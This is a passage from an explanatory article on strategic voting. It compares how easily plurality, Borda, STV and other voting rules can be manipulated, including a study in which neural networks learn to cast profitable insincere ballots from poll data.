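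*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura 2026) studies rules that use only each voter's first choice. If such a rule treats voters alike, always elects a majority's first choice and never makes a winner lose because they gained a vote, the number for n voters is exactly n/2, rounded up. Plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order is one of these rules. With 100 voters the number is 50, one fewer than in the other model, where a tie counts as a separate outcome.

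Yoshimura also shows that voters may need little information to manipulate a rule even if it is manipulable in very few elections. Under one such rule, a fixed candidate z wins unless all voters name the same other candidate. When there are more voters than candidates, this rule has the fewest manipulable elections of any first-choice rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win. But a voter who sees a single ballot for q knows that her favourite, p, can't win. If she prefers q to z, she can safely name q, because at worst z still wins.

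The RAT-degree is based on the most helpful ballots a voter could see. If she sees fifty-one ballots that don't rule out her favourite, she may still have no safe lie. The RAT-degree also doesn't account for voters who accept a small risk, or for information such as polls, which rarely reveal how any particular person will vote.

### Learning to lie from polls

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested whether a voter could learn to manipulate from this kind of summary. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes, each for one of eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received how much one voter valued each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as the plurality scores, the winner if everyone voted honestly, or the result of every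 head-to-head contest. It then chose a ranking for her to submit, from 720 possible rankings when there were 6 candidates.

Holliday and colleagues measured how much a voter gained on average compared with voting honestly, as a share of the difference in value between her best and worst candidates. If she values the candidates at 1, 0.6 and 0, she gains 0.6 by changing the winner from the last to the second. They compared each network with an ideal manipulator who sees every other ballot and always casts the best one in response. They drew the elections from three models of how voters form preferences.

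Plurality and especially Borda were easy to exploit. Under Borda, even small neural networks could learn to manipulate profitably knowing only who would win each head-to-head contest. STV was quite resistant when information was limited, although an ideal manipulator could gain more under STV than under some of the other rules. Maximin and Split Cycle, a newer rule based on head-to-head margins, were the least manipulable overall. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks couldn't profit under either rule.

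Knowing the order of the candidates in a first-choice poll was about as useful for manipulating plurality as knowing their exact scores. With six candidates, even the exact scores were almost useless for manipulating the other seven rules.

The networks also learned to manipulate Nanson's rule in two of the three models, although manipulating it is NP-hard for a single voter. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, which applies only when the number of candidates can grow. Holliday and colleagues didn't test veto, k-approval, Bucklin or coalitions, and their method becomes impractical with more than six candidates. The other voters were honest, so the experiments don't show what happens when everybody uses a network.

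### Where the orders disagree

The table sets these measures beside the complexity results for votes of equal weight. In the last column, a larger number means better protection.

| Rule | Finding a coalition's ballots | Frequency threshold, four candidates | Honest votes one lie can be worth | Ballots to know for a safe lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | 1/5 | about n/2 | about n/2 |
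| Veto | easy | 1 | no limit | about n/m |
| k-approval, k ≥ 2 | easy | 1 for 2-approval | no limit | roughly n/m to n/2 |
| Bucklin | easy | 1/3 | n − 1 | at most about n/2 |
| Borda | hard | 2/5 | m − 2 | roughly n/m to n/2 |
| STV | hard, even for one voter | 0 | n − 1 | no result |

Plurality, veto and Bucklin are all computationally easy to manipulate, but they differ widely on the other measures. Veto does badly on all of them. Plurality does better than Bucklin on frequency and leverage, although manipulating it takes less computation.

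Borda is computationally harder for a coalition to manipulate than any of these three. Even so, its frequency threshold is higher than those of plurality and Bucklin, and a small network can learn to manipulate it with little information. This is consistent with Borda's low leverage, because chances to lie may be common even if a few honest votes can achieve as much as any one of those lies.

STV, by contrast, is rarely manipulable in the Netflix data and difficult to learn to manipulate from limited information, but in the worst case a single lie can have as much effect as nearly doubling the electorate with honest supporters. STV is also NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate, so ranking the rules by computational hardness happens to agree with ranking them by how rarely manipulation is possible. But the hardness doesn't explain the low rate, which measures whether a successful manipulation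 exists, whether or not anybody could find it. Durand's elections had at most eleven candidates, and with eleven the exponential factor in the branching algorithm for STV is only about 200.
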